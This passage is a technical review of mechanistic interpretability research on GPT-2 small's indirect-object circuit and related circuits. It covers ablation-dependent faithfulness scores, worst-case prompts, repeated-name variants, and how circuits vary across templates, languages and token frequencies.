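Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their work. They never ablated the MLPs while testing the circuit, although removing the first MLP reversed the model's preference between the names, and so did removing all the later ones together. They did not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. A first look at GPT-2 medium suggested a more complex mechanism. They also used the circuit to design adversarial prompts that repeat both names, which raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from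 0.7 percent to 23.4 percent. They tested only the model on these prompts and left the circuit's behavior on them for later work.

### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways and found that the 87 percent score depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although they described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions. Ablating connections instead raised the score substantially. When the test also took token positions into account, which brought it closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100 percent. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. Averaging over more prompts gave higher scores.

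*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that the 26-head circuit scored 0.956 by the normalized formula under mean ablation, which makes the explanation look nearly complete. Under resample ablation it scored 0.644, with more than a third of the effect missing.

The choice of ablation partly defines the task, so neither figure is simply the right one. This holds even when the algorithm is known, as in the tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code. Miller and colleagues examined one that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt, so the circuit must include that connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which a circuit must stay faithful over a continuous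 range of replacement activations, and uses formal verification to check it.

Scores also vary between prompts when the method stays the same. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores for single prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and that scores for a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Extreme scores can come from a small denominator, but that doesn't explain the wide middle range. On many prompts, the circuit recovers much more or much less of the logit difference than it does on average.

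The components found also depend on the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated automated circuit searches on resampled versions of the same datasets. Averaged over several models and tasks, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.561. For the indirect-object task, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that each combination of corruption method and metric finds a different, incomplete subset of the heads.

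### The worst prompts for three circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit departs furthest from its model. They tested the indirect-object circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences about an event that lasted "from the year 1694 to 16", where any two digits above 94 are right. The docstring circuit belongs to a four-layer model without MLPs. Its task is to read a Python function whose description covers some of the parameters and to name the next one.

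For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt, with resample ablation from the corrupted one, and computed the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's. A divergence of d means that the circuit gives a token, on average, 1/e^d of the probability that the model gives it, where the average is geometric and weighted by the model's probabilities.

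In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let any corrupted prompt be paired with any clean one. The original datasets paired prompts more narrowly. In the indirect-object task, for example, the corrupted prompt had different names from the clean one but the same place and object. The two researchers repeated the measurement with the original pairing as a check.

| Circuit | Free pairing: mean | Free pairing: maximum | Original pairing: mean | Original pairing: maximum |
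|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

They defend free pairing by arguing that the proposed mechanism doesn't use the place or the object, so replacing that information should do no harm. This is a fair test of the claim, but a mean of 5.15 is already a failure on typical pairs, since it corresponds to about 1/170 of the model's probability. In eight of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them", a natural way to finish the corrupted sentence, in which a third person gives something to two others. The ablated components probably carried over information about what kind of word comes next, which the three-step account doesn't try to explain.

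The free-pairing values also conflict with some of the outputs listed beside them. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's most likely token was the right name, to which the model also gave a high probability. The most likely of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens must have a probability of at least 1/50,257, which should keep the divergence below about 11, but the reported values are 13.50 and 13.35. The outputs listed for the original pairing show no such conflict, so those results are safer to rely on.

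They are also more damaging to the explanation. With the original pairing, the indirect-object circuit looks good on average, since a divergence of 0.59 leaves it with a little over half the model's probability on the expected tokens. But the average hides much larger divergences. One pair in a hundred exceeded 2.49, which corresponds to about a twelfth of the model's probability. In all ten of the worst pairs listed, the model predicted the right name and the circuit predicted the repeated one. One sentence has Stephen and Jacob enjoying themselves at a house before "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction was "Stephen", while the circuit's was "Jacob", 6.5 logits ahead of any other token. All ten sentences come from the same template and differ only in the names, the place and the object.

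These failures show that the circuit's 26 heads are not enough to complete every sentence from the templates correctly, but they don't prove that the three-step account is wrong. The model answered these prompts correctly, so it may follow the three steps with help from heads outside the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that agreement on one input is weak evidence that a circuit and its model run the same algorithm. By the same reasoning, disagreement on one input is weak evidence that they run different algorithms.

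### Kisses, necklaces and a parameter called "file"

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst indirect-object prompts often involved romantic objects. With free pairing, six of the ten worst pairs had a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. They suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones.

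The ten pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of them share a single sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss. Another four involve a basketball, including the worst pair. Still, when the researchers grouped all million pairs by object, the circuit also did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, and these objects appear in seven of the ten worst pairs with the original pairing. The object clearly affects how well the circuit does, but it is less clear that romance is the reason.

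*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* identifies part of the missing mechanism using prompts where the model makes mistakes. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit reproduced only 15.2 percent of those mistakes, despite its score of 0.956. It usually gave the right name instead. Adding other heads at 63 selected combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on a separate test set. The circuit's agreement with the model on prompts the model answers correctly fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent.

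The researchers examined the 137 mistakes that the additions had recovered. They replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with what it would have been for "snack". This change alone restored the right name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So information about the object influences which name the model predicts, partly through heads in the original circuit. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters. It also covers only cases where the model was wrong, whereas in the worst cases from the original pairing the model was right and the circuit was wrong.

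The docstring circuit's failures with free pairing had a simpler pattern. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, a function with parameters called "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", which was not a parameter of the function in the clean prompt, so components outside the circuit must be able to carry parameter names to the output. With the original pairing, the circuit usually predicted a parameter of the right function, but one that had already appeared in the description.

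The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs with free pairing, its first choice matched the model's. Those pairs were predictably hard, since most combined a late year such as 1694, which allows very few endings, with a corrupted year ending in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

A score of 87 percent is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to two compiled Tracr circuits and four published ones. Three of the tests are strict:

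- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score should be statistically unrelated to the model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing at least 90 percent of randomly added edges does.

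| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit outscores the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical by design |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of edges and required only that each head matter in at least one situation. The docstring circuit passed only the minimality test, and that pass is doubtful because an appendix to Shi and colleagues' paper lists it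 among the circuits that are not minimal.

The published circuits did better on two more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. But removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were set to zero, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by this kind of test alone.

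The greater-than circuit failed all three strict tests but had by far the best worst-case results. The equivalence test measures only whether the circuit or the model scores higher, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on nearly every input fails. The indirect-object circuit came closer to passing that test, but on some sentences it confidently gives the wrong name. These errors are a worse fault than a small shortfall on nearly every input if the goal is to know whether an explanation will hold on the next prompt.

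In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many prompts are needed to test claims that a few heads carry the answer to the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design. They count a set of heads as sufficient if swapping in its output from another prompt switches the model to that prompt's answer often enough, for example more than 90 percent of the time. When such a claim was narrowly false, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38 percent of the time. Their procedure keeps sampling prompts until the evidence is strong enough to limit false claims to 5 percent. But it certifies only a success rate over the whole prompt distribution, so the swap can still fail on nearly a tenth of the prompts.

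## The indirect-object circuit when both names are repeated

The worst prompts for the indirect-object circuit came from a search through a million random pairs. Nainani and colleagues (2024) instead wrote prompts that repeat both names. These should defeat the circuit's three-step algorithm, which finds the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one. The researchers ran both GPT-2 small and the 26-head circuit on these prompts. The circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the model did, which they traced to the test procedure.

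### Sentences with no name left over

The new prompts mention the right name more often. The researchers call the variants DoubleIO and TripleIO, where IO stands for indirect object, the person who receives something. These sentences illustrate the pattern:

| Variant | Example | Names left after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to | Mary |
| DoubleIO | Mary and John went to the store. Mary felt tired. John gave a drink to | None |
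| TripleIO | Mary and John went to the store. Mary felt tired, so Mary sat down. John gave a drink to | None |

In the last two sentences, the second step removes both "John" and "Mary", so the third step has no name left to output. A model that followed the algorithm exactly would favor neither name, and its average logit difference should be near 0. If the model suppressed a name more strongly the more often it occurred, TripleIO sentences would shift its output toward "John".

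Wang and colleagues also described the algorithm more loosely, as picking whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. That rule gives "Mary" for all three sentences. The two rules always agree on the original templates, so we can't tell from the model's answers there which one it follows.

Their own adversarial prompts had already suggested that neither rule is quite right. Adding a sentence about the right name lowered the model's logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding one about the wrong name left it at 3.64, so the added length didn't cause the drop. The subject rule doesn't predict this drop, and the three-step algorithm doesn't predict that the right name would still have the higher logit on average.

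### A circuit that does better than its model

Nainani and colleagues measured the average logit difference on each variant for the whole model and for the original circuit alone. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's average divided by the model's.

| Variant | Model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

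The model makes the right name about 32 times as probable as the wrong one on base prompts, 8 times on DoubleIO and 3 times on TripleIO. The circuit's ratio on TripleIO is about 24, close to its ratio on the base prompts, so the score of 2.59 comes almost entirely from the model getting worse. How much worse the model gets also depends on the wording. Wang and colleagues found a logit difference of 1.23 with only one extra mention of the right name, compared with 2.12 on DoubleIO.

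The circuit's better result on TripleIO counts against it as an explanation. A circuit explanation is a claim about how the model produces its output, and that output includes the model's lower confidence on these prompts. The circuit shows no such drop in confidence, so something the circuit leaves out must cause it. Someone who used the circuit to predict the model's behavior would expect extra mentions of "Mary" to be nearly harmless, but they are an easy way to cause errors.

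Whether overshoot matters depends on what the circuit is for. The *MIB* (2025) benchmark has one summary score that rewards overshoot and another that penalizes it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends the first score for finding components that help the model succeed and the second for explaining the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behavior. By the second score, a faithfulness of 1.29 is a larger error than the 0.90 on the base prompts, and 2.59 is a very large one.

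The choice of ablation method can also make a circuit score higher than the full model, as it did when Miller and colleagues retested this circuit on its original templates. That doesn't explain the result here, because Nainani and colleagues compared the circuit across prompt variants, and it scored lower than the model on the base prompts.

### S2 hacking

They call the cause "S2 hacking". S2 is the second mention of the subject, which is the second "John" in the examples. The circuit includes each head only at particular token positions, and it includes the duplicate-token heads only at S2. On a DoubleIO prompt this has the following effect:

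1. In the intact model, the duplicate-token heads can work at any position. At the second "John" they can mark "John" as repeated, and at the second "Mary" they can do the same for "Mary".
2. The S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from repeated names, can therefore pick up two marks. On their adversarial prompts, Wang and colleagues saw these heads attend to the second mention of the right name as well as to S2. Some of the suppression can then fall on "Mary", which would shrink the model's logit difference.
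3. To test the circuit alone, the researcher ablates every path outside it. The original circuit has no path from the second "Mary", because the base prompts contain no such token. The repeated subject is now the only input left to the duplicate-token heads.
4. The S-inhibition heads receive only the mark on "John". The name movers avoid "John" and copy "Mary", just as they do on a base prompt.

The circuit gets the right answer because the test cuts off the other positions, which removes the signal that the other name is also repeated. Whoever labels one position S2 has already decided which of the two repeated names is the subject. The intact model has to distinguish them without that label, and the circuit explanation doesn't cover how it does so. The problem doesn't arise on base prompts, because "John" is the only repeated name and there is no competing signal to remove.

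This is a concrete example of Miller and colleagues' argument that the ablation helps define the task. The researcher intends to ask which repeated name the model should drop, but the ablated network only has to drop the one name whose repetition it can still detect.

Rai and colleagues tested circuits on a similar variant with a different kind of ablation. One of their prompts inserts a remark about Mary talking on the phone before John gives a drink to someone. For the ablated connections, they used activations from a prompt in which a random name replaces the second "John" but "Mary" still occurs twice, so those activations can still mark "Mary" as repeated. Their circuits also list connections without token positions, so a duplicate-token head in the circuit can work at both repeated names.

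Under these conditions, circuits found on base prompts did not outperform their models. By the normalized formula, the circuit for GPT-2 small scored 0.61 or 0.95 on the phone-call variant, depending on which of two discovery methods produced it. (A third method produced a circuit that barely worked even on base prompts.) The base circuits for two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.85 and 0.83. This would be expected if S2 hacking depends on cutting off the second "Mary". The comparison was not controlled, however, because the circuits, the faithfulness formula, and the ablation all differed.

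### Ten new edges for each extra mention

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each variant.

| | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads reused | All 26 | All 26 |
| Edges added | 10 | 20 |
| Edge overlap with the original circuit | About 92% | About 85% |
| Faithfulness of the new circuit | About 0.77 | About 0.78 |

The new edges come from the additional input tokens, with ten for each extra mention of the correct name. Since neither new circuit drops any of the old edges, the overlap figures imply that the original circuit has roughly 115 edges by this count.

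Adding these edges makes the circuit worse at the task. A faithfulness of 0.77 on DoubleIO corresponds to a logit difference of about 1.6, compared with 2.72 for the original circuit. On TripleIO, the logit difference falls from 3.17 to about 1.0. This is good evidence for the explanation of S2 hacking, because restoring the paths from the repeated "Mary" also restores the model's weaker preference for the correct name.

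The new TripleIO circuit describes the model much better than the original did. Its logit difference is off from the model's by about 0.3, compared with 1.9 for the original. On DoubleIO, the error shrinks only from 0.6 to about 0.5 and changes from too high to too low. Both new circuits still leave out more than a fifth of the model's logit difference. The complete overlap in heads means only that the search added no heads, and heads outside the circuit could still contribute to the missing part. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found that such heads help produce the model's mistakes even on ordinary indirect-object prompts.

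### What carried over

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well beyond the prompts it was designed for. The reuse of all 26 heads supports this conclusion. The same heads take input from more positions, and the change is regular, with the second extra mention adding as many edges as the first. GPT-2 small could have handled the extra mentions with a separate set of heads, or bypassed duplicate detection, which no longer singles out one name when both are repeated.

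The case for generalization has to rest on the rediscovered circuits, because the original circuit's high scores on the variants are much weaker support. The original circuit keeps giving the right name where the algorithm should fail, but this success is explained by S2 hacking, which happens only when the rest of the model is ablated.

Those circuits can also support the less favorable conclusion that the parts carried over but the stated algorithm did not. The rule "drop any name that occurs twice" gives no answer on either variant, yet the model usually produces one. If the same heads produce that answer, they must be doing something other than the three steps, and perhaps they were doing it on the base prompts too. They might compare the repeated names and suppress "John" more strongly, for example because it was repeated more recently. On a base prompt, that computation would be indistinguishable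 from dropping the only repeated name.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that we can infer little about a model's algorithm from its reuse of heads across tasks. It compares the indirect-object task with one in which the model reads a list of colored objects and must name the color of one. In both tasks, heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later heads use this signal to decide what to copy. But the signal has opposite effects in the two tasks, which a list of the shared heads would not show. It marks a name to ignore in the indirect-object task, while in the color task it helps the model find the word to copy.

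Nainani and colleagues also found a head that favors whichever name came first in the sentence, a preference that is not part of the three steps. The head would help when the right name comes first and hurt when the wrong name does, regardless of how often either is repeated. In a dataset with equal numbers of both orders, much of this effect would cancel out in the average, so a good overall score could hide it.

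The evidence therefore suggests that the heads carry over to the new prompts but the algorithm does not. Knowing which heads are involved isn't enough to predict which name the model will choose in a new sentence. The looser subject rule picks the right name on all three variants, but it doesn't explain why the model's confidence falls.

To narrow down the real computation, a researcher could replace the duplicate-token heads' output at the second "Mary" with their output for an unrepeated name and check whether the logit difference returns to its base level. A researcher could also change which repetition comes last, as in "Mary and John went to the store. John, who saw that Mary was tired, gave a drink to". A model that suppresses the most recently repeated name would now favor "John", while one that tracks the subject of the last clause would still favor "Mary".

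### One small model and two variants

The experiments used 200 prompts for each variant, which is enough for the main result. Rai and colleagues used the same number. When they scored GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuits on two random resamples of the same prompts, the scores differed by less than 0.10 at least 95 percent of the time. Although their formula is different, noise of that size could not explain the difference between 0.90 and 2.59, but it could easily explain the one between 0.77 and 0.78.

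The choice of variants is a more serious limit. Nainani and colleagues wrote both by hand, and both change the number of times the right name occurs. The pattern of ten edges per mention comes from two data points and may not continue in a long story with dozens of mentions.

Larger models may also handle these sentences differently. On the phone-call variant, Rai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.4 percent for GPT-2 small, 99.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 100 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The repeated name rarely changes the two larger models' answers, though it may still affect their internal computation.

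Even the ordinary task can depend on different heads in different models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. In one, ablating the previous-token heads reduced accuracy by 82 percentage points, while ablating only the heads that resembled name movers raised it by 7. In OLMo, ablating the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 6 points, and ablating the five top-ranked S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32. In OLMoE, ablating the five top-ranked name movers lowered accuracy by 18 points. The reuse of all 26 heads was found in GPT-2 small, so each of these models would need its own test with repeated names.

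## Indirect-object circuits across word order, templates and languages

Most searches for the indirect-object circuit average their scores over sentences in both name orders, so they would blend two circuits into one if the model handled the orders differently. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tracing a separate circuit for each sentence. A later version, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026), adds sentences in four languages.

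### Tracing a circuit from one forward pass

Franco and colleagues use a method called ACC++ to identify which outputs of earlier components cause each attention head to attend where it does. The method needs one ordinary forward pass and no counterfactual prompts.

Before normalization, a head's attention from position d to position s depends on the score

x_d · Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(x_s · v_k)

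Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at positions d and s, and Ω is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, with strengths σ_k. A pair raises the score when the stream at d points along u_k and the stream at s points along v_k. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

The tracing works backward from the output:

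1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the right name.
2. For each attention head among them, divide the streams it reads into the outputs of earlier components, and divide each output by channel. Every combination of component and channel is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight. Because a head's weights sum to 1, a signal that also draws attention to other tokens counts for less.
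4. Remove candidates, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below 2.5/n, where n is the number of tokens available to the head. With 15 tokens, the cutoff is about 0.17.
5. Keep the removed candidates as edges of the circuit, and repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

Most of the signals use a single channel, so an edge partly specifies what information passes, as well as where it goes. The removal in step 4 only recalculates one head's attention, so it is weak evidence about any effect on the model's answer. But Franco and colleagues also intervened on the signals in the running model, which changed task performance more than intervening on random signals did.

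They built 3,000 prompts from 15 templates, with 100 prompts for each of two name orders per template. The correct completion is the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (Justin) and the second in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (Kelly). In each of three models, they traced every prompt that the model completed correctly. The models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, and Google's larger Gemma-2 2B.

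### Two models, two kinds of grouping

Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the closest groups, as measured by Jaccard distance (1 minus Jaccard similarity). GPT-2's circuits divided mainly by name order. Pythia's divided by wording, with little sign of a split by order. Gemma's tended to divide by order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups mixed both name orders and wordings.

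The groups were clearest when the comparison included the channels as well as the edges. Different templates looked more alike when it included only heads and MLPs. The models seem to use much the same components for all the templates but vary the connections between those components and what passes through them.

Franco and colleagues also divided the average distance between circuits that share an order or a wording by the average distance between circuits in the whole dataset. A ratio of 1 would mean that circuits sharing the property are, on average, no more alike than circuits in the dataset as a whole.

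| Model | Same name order | Same wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

These ratios make the groups look much looser than the word "cluster" suggests. Since the dataset has equal numbers of both orders, GPT-2's ratios imply that circuits from opposite orders are only about 6 percent further apart than circuits from the same order. By this measure, wording matters about as much as order even in GPT-2. However, the ratios understate differences in overlap when most distances are near the maximum of 1. For example, an overall average similarity of 0.20 would mean averages of about 0.22 within an order and 0.18 between orders. Even then, most of the variation would be among sentences with the same order.

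### How GPT-2 finds "Kelly" and "Justin"

To compare two groups of circuits, Franco and colleagues took the circuit from each with the smallest average distance to the rest of its group, then measured whether the signals arriving at each head point in the same direction. In GPT-2, head 5.9 (layer 5, head 9, counting from 0) receives nearly identical signals in the circuits for the two name orders. The signals that reach head 3.2 at the attending position in one circuit closely match those that reach head 4.7 in the other, so one head replaces the other. Head 9.9, a name mover, appears in both circuits, but the signals it receives at the final "to" point in partly opposite directions.

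In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at the final "to". The match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly" and copy that name to the output.

This can't work for Justin and Daniel, because the correct name comes first. Instead, early heads mark "Justin" as a "structural or sequence-completing token", and head 8.6 writes a signal about tokens that mirror an earlier element. Head 9.9 again matches the signal to the mark and copies the name. Both circuits also mark the correct name as a proper noun, mostly through the same five MLPs, which helps the name mover attend to it.

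The descriptions are the weakest part of this account. A language model wrote them from the 40 passages in which each signal was strongest, and a judge model then used them to tell such passages from random ones. The judge's median accuracy for GPT-2 was 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judge did reliably better than chance for 63 percent of GPT-2's signals, 50 percent of Pythia's and 31 percent of Gemma's. A description like "structural or sequence-completing token" also doesn't explain why the signal would favor "Justin" over "Daniel". The two sentences differ in wording as well as order, so some of the differences between their circuits may come from the wording.

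*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how GPT-2 small processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence beginning "When Mary and John". The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally has one meaning, which an attention head usually doesn't. The two sentences involved the same attention heads but completely different features.

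With John first, "Mary" activates a feature for names that follow "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature that favors "and", because "and" followed the first "John". At the final "to", this triggers a search for a name after "and", which leads the name mover to "Mary". This may explain how the induction heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. With Mary first, "Mary" instead activates a feature for the likely main topic of a text. The repeated "John" suppresses the search for a name after "and", and the model retrieves the main topic.

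Ge and colleagues warn that their analysis, which covers one pair of sentences, might not generalize to other inputs. Still, two different methods showed that GPT-2 small identifies a name after "and" by its position in the pair of names, and uses some other cue for a name before "and".

### Different signals or different mechanisms

The same mechanism could produce different signals for the two word orders. A program that stores the position of the repeated name in a variable would store "first" for one order and "second" for the other, and run the same code on both. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position. If GPT-2 encoded the two positions as opposite directions, that would explain why head 9.9 receives roughly opposite signals for the two orders.

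Franco and colleagues instead conclude that GPT-2 has more than one circuit for recognizing parallel structure. Two findings support this conclusion. The marks on "Kelly" and "Justin" come from different earlier heads, and the descriptions are not mirror images. A single variable with two values doesn't predict either finding. To help decide, a researcher could use an interchange intervention to transfer the "second item" signals from the sentence about Jack and Kelly into the one about Justin and Daniel, and check whether the name mover switches to "Daniel".

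In Pythia, a difference between two groups looks more like an added step. Franco and colleagues compared the circuits for "While Marco and William were working at the store, Marco gave a computer to" and "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to". Most heads had a close counterpart in the other circuit, usually the same head acting on the corresponding word. The second circuit also used head 4.5 at the final "to", apparently because that sentence contains "to" twice and the model has to distinguish the one that introduces the recipient. Other pairs of Pythia's templates matched poorly, even where the same heads had the same role. So the distance between two circuits may reflect either an extra "to" or a real change of method.

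### English, French, Spanish and Portuguese

To compare languages, Franco and colleagues translated four templates and used names natural to each language, which gave 800 sentences. They traced the circuits for these sentences in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLPs involved were active in all four languages. But when the comparison included edges and channels, the circuits grouped by language in both models, and in mGPT they also grouped by name order. The researchers concluded that the signals are often language-specific.

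A signal could differ between languages and still serve the same function in each. A head that finds the word before the recipient has to recognize "to" in English, "à" in French and "para" in Portuguese, and the vectors for those words differ. The Spanish sentences also contain an extra pronoun, "le", as in "le dio una bebida a".

In Gemma, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how much their syntax differs and how distantly they are related, but not with four other measures, such as differences in their sounds. These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages. English is the only one of the four languages that doesn't descend from Latin, so the correlations may mostly reflect how English differs from the other three.

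Some signals seem to be shared across languages. When Gemma was given "Mary gave me a book and a card" followed by an unfinished French translation, it predicted "carte", French for "card". Many signals in the circuit for this prediction resembled those in the circuit for an unfinished English sentence. Two additional heads attended from the French article to the English word "card". However, the threshold for a match was lenient, at a cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction.

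### Do unlimited templates rule out a complete circuit?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from variation of this kind. The study first reduces one source of noise. Where Hanna and colleagues multiplied the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient, the new method, CEAP, multiplies step by step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

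A large gradient then adds nothing where the activation does not change. Circuits that CEAP found on different samples from the same template overlapped at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

The study then found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and compared their edges. The circuits again grouped by template. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2's templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Circuits also differed by template on the indirect-object data, which had seven wordings in two name orders. But GPT-2's circuits for this task missed the study's own standard, an average faithfulness error below 0.2, even with 6,000 edges (about 20 percent of the model). So the comparison shows which edges scored highest, but is weak evidence about complete circuits.

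In two coding tasks, the circuits for different templates were faithful but not the same. In an ordinary model trained on code, the average Jaccard similarity between templates was 0.37 for closing a quotation and 0.39 for continuing after "else" or "elif". Circuits of equal size with those scores share a little over half their edges, far more than random selections would. Circuits still differed between templates in ten models trained with most weights fixed at zero, which makes circuits smaller. Their scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.45.

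The paper argues from these results that models run redundant algorithms, using different ones for different templates. It therefore expresses doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit when the possible templates are unlimited. For the same reason, nobody can be sure how changing a known circuit will affect the model on a new template.

Different edges may not mean different algorithms. Heads 3.2 and 4.7 in GPT-2 receive much the same signals in different circuits, and Pythia's extra head mostly handles a repeated "to". Different edges can also be an artifact of the search. In the paper's own example of failed transfer, overlap was a poor guide to function. Two subject-verb circuits in GPT-2 small had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.13. Running the first on the second's prompt made the wrong verb form more probable than the right one, by 22 percentage points, but running the second on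 the first's prompt kept 73 percent of the full model's preference for the right form.

If each new template adds fewer new edges than the last, the combined circuit levels off, and a finite search could find nearly all of it even though the number of templates is unlimited. This is plausible for close variants, because Franco and colleagues found only a few groups, and each extra mention of a name consistently added ten edges in the previous section's experiments. But the combined circuit might be too large to explain much, since even 6,000 edges are not enough for single prompts.

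The templates are also a narrow sample. All 14 indirect-object templates in *Demystifying Variance* join the two names with "and", and the feature that Ge and colleagues found marks a name that follows that word. In "Mary met John at the store, and then John gave a drink to", no name directly follows "and", so GPT-2 would need another cue to tell the names apart. Wording like this is more likely to change the computation than another template that joins the names with "and".

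The warning about control needs less evidence than the claim about algorithms. If the model uses different edges on two templates, a researcher who edits only the edges found on one will miss those specific to the other, even if both sets perform the same computation.

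## When different-looking circuits compute the same thing

Two sentence templates differ in grammar and word order, which may call for different processing. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed most of this confound by keeping the task and prompt layout fixed and changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits they found still differed, but they found almost no sign that the differences changed what the circuits do. They call this mismatch phantom specialization.

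### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The task is literal sequence copying, which Niu and colleagues introduced. Each prompt contains five tokens, then a target token, then ten distractors, then the first five tokens again, and the model has to produce the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text, except in a control condition that mixes the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three datasets per condition and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

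| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

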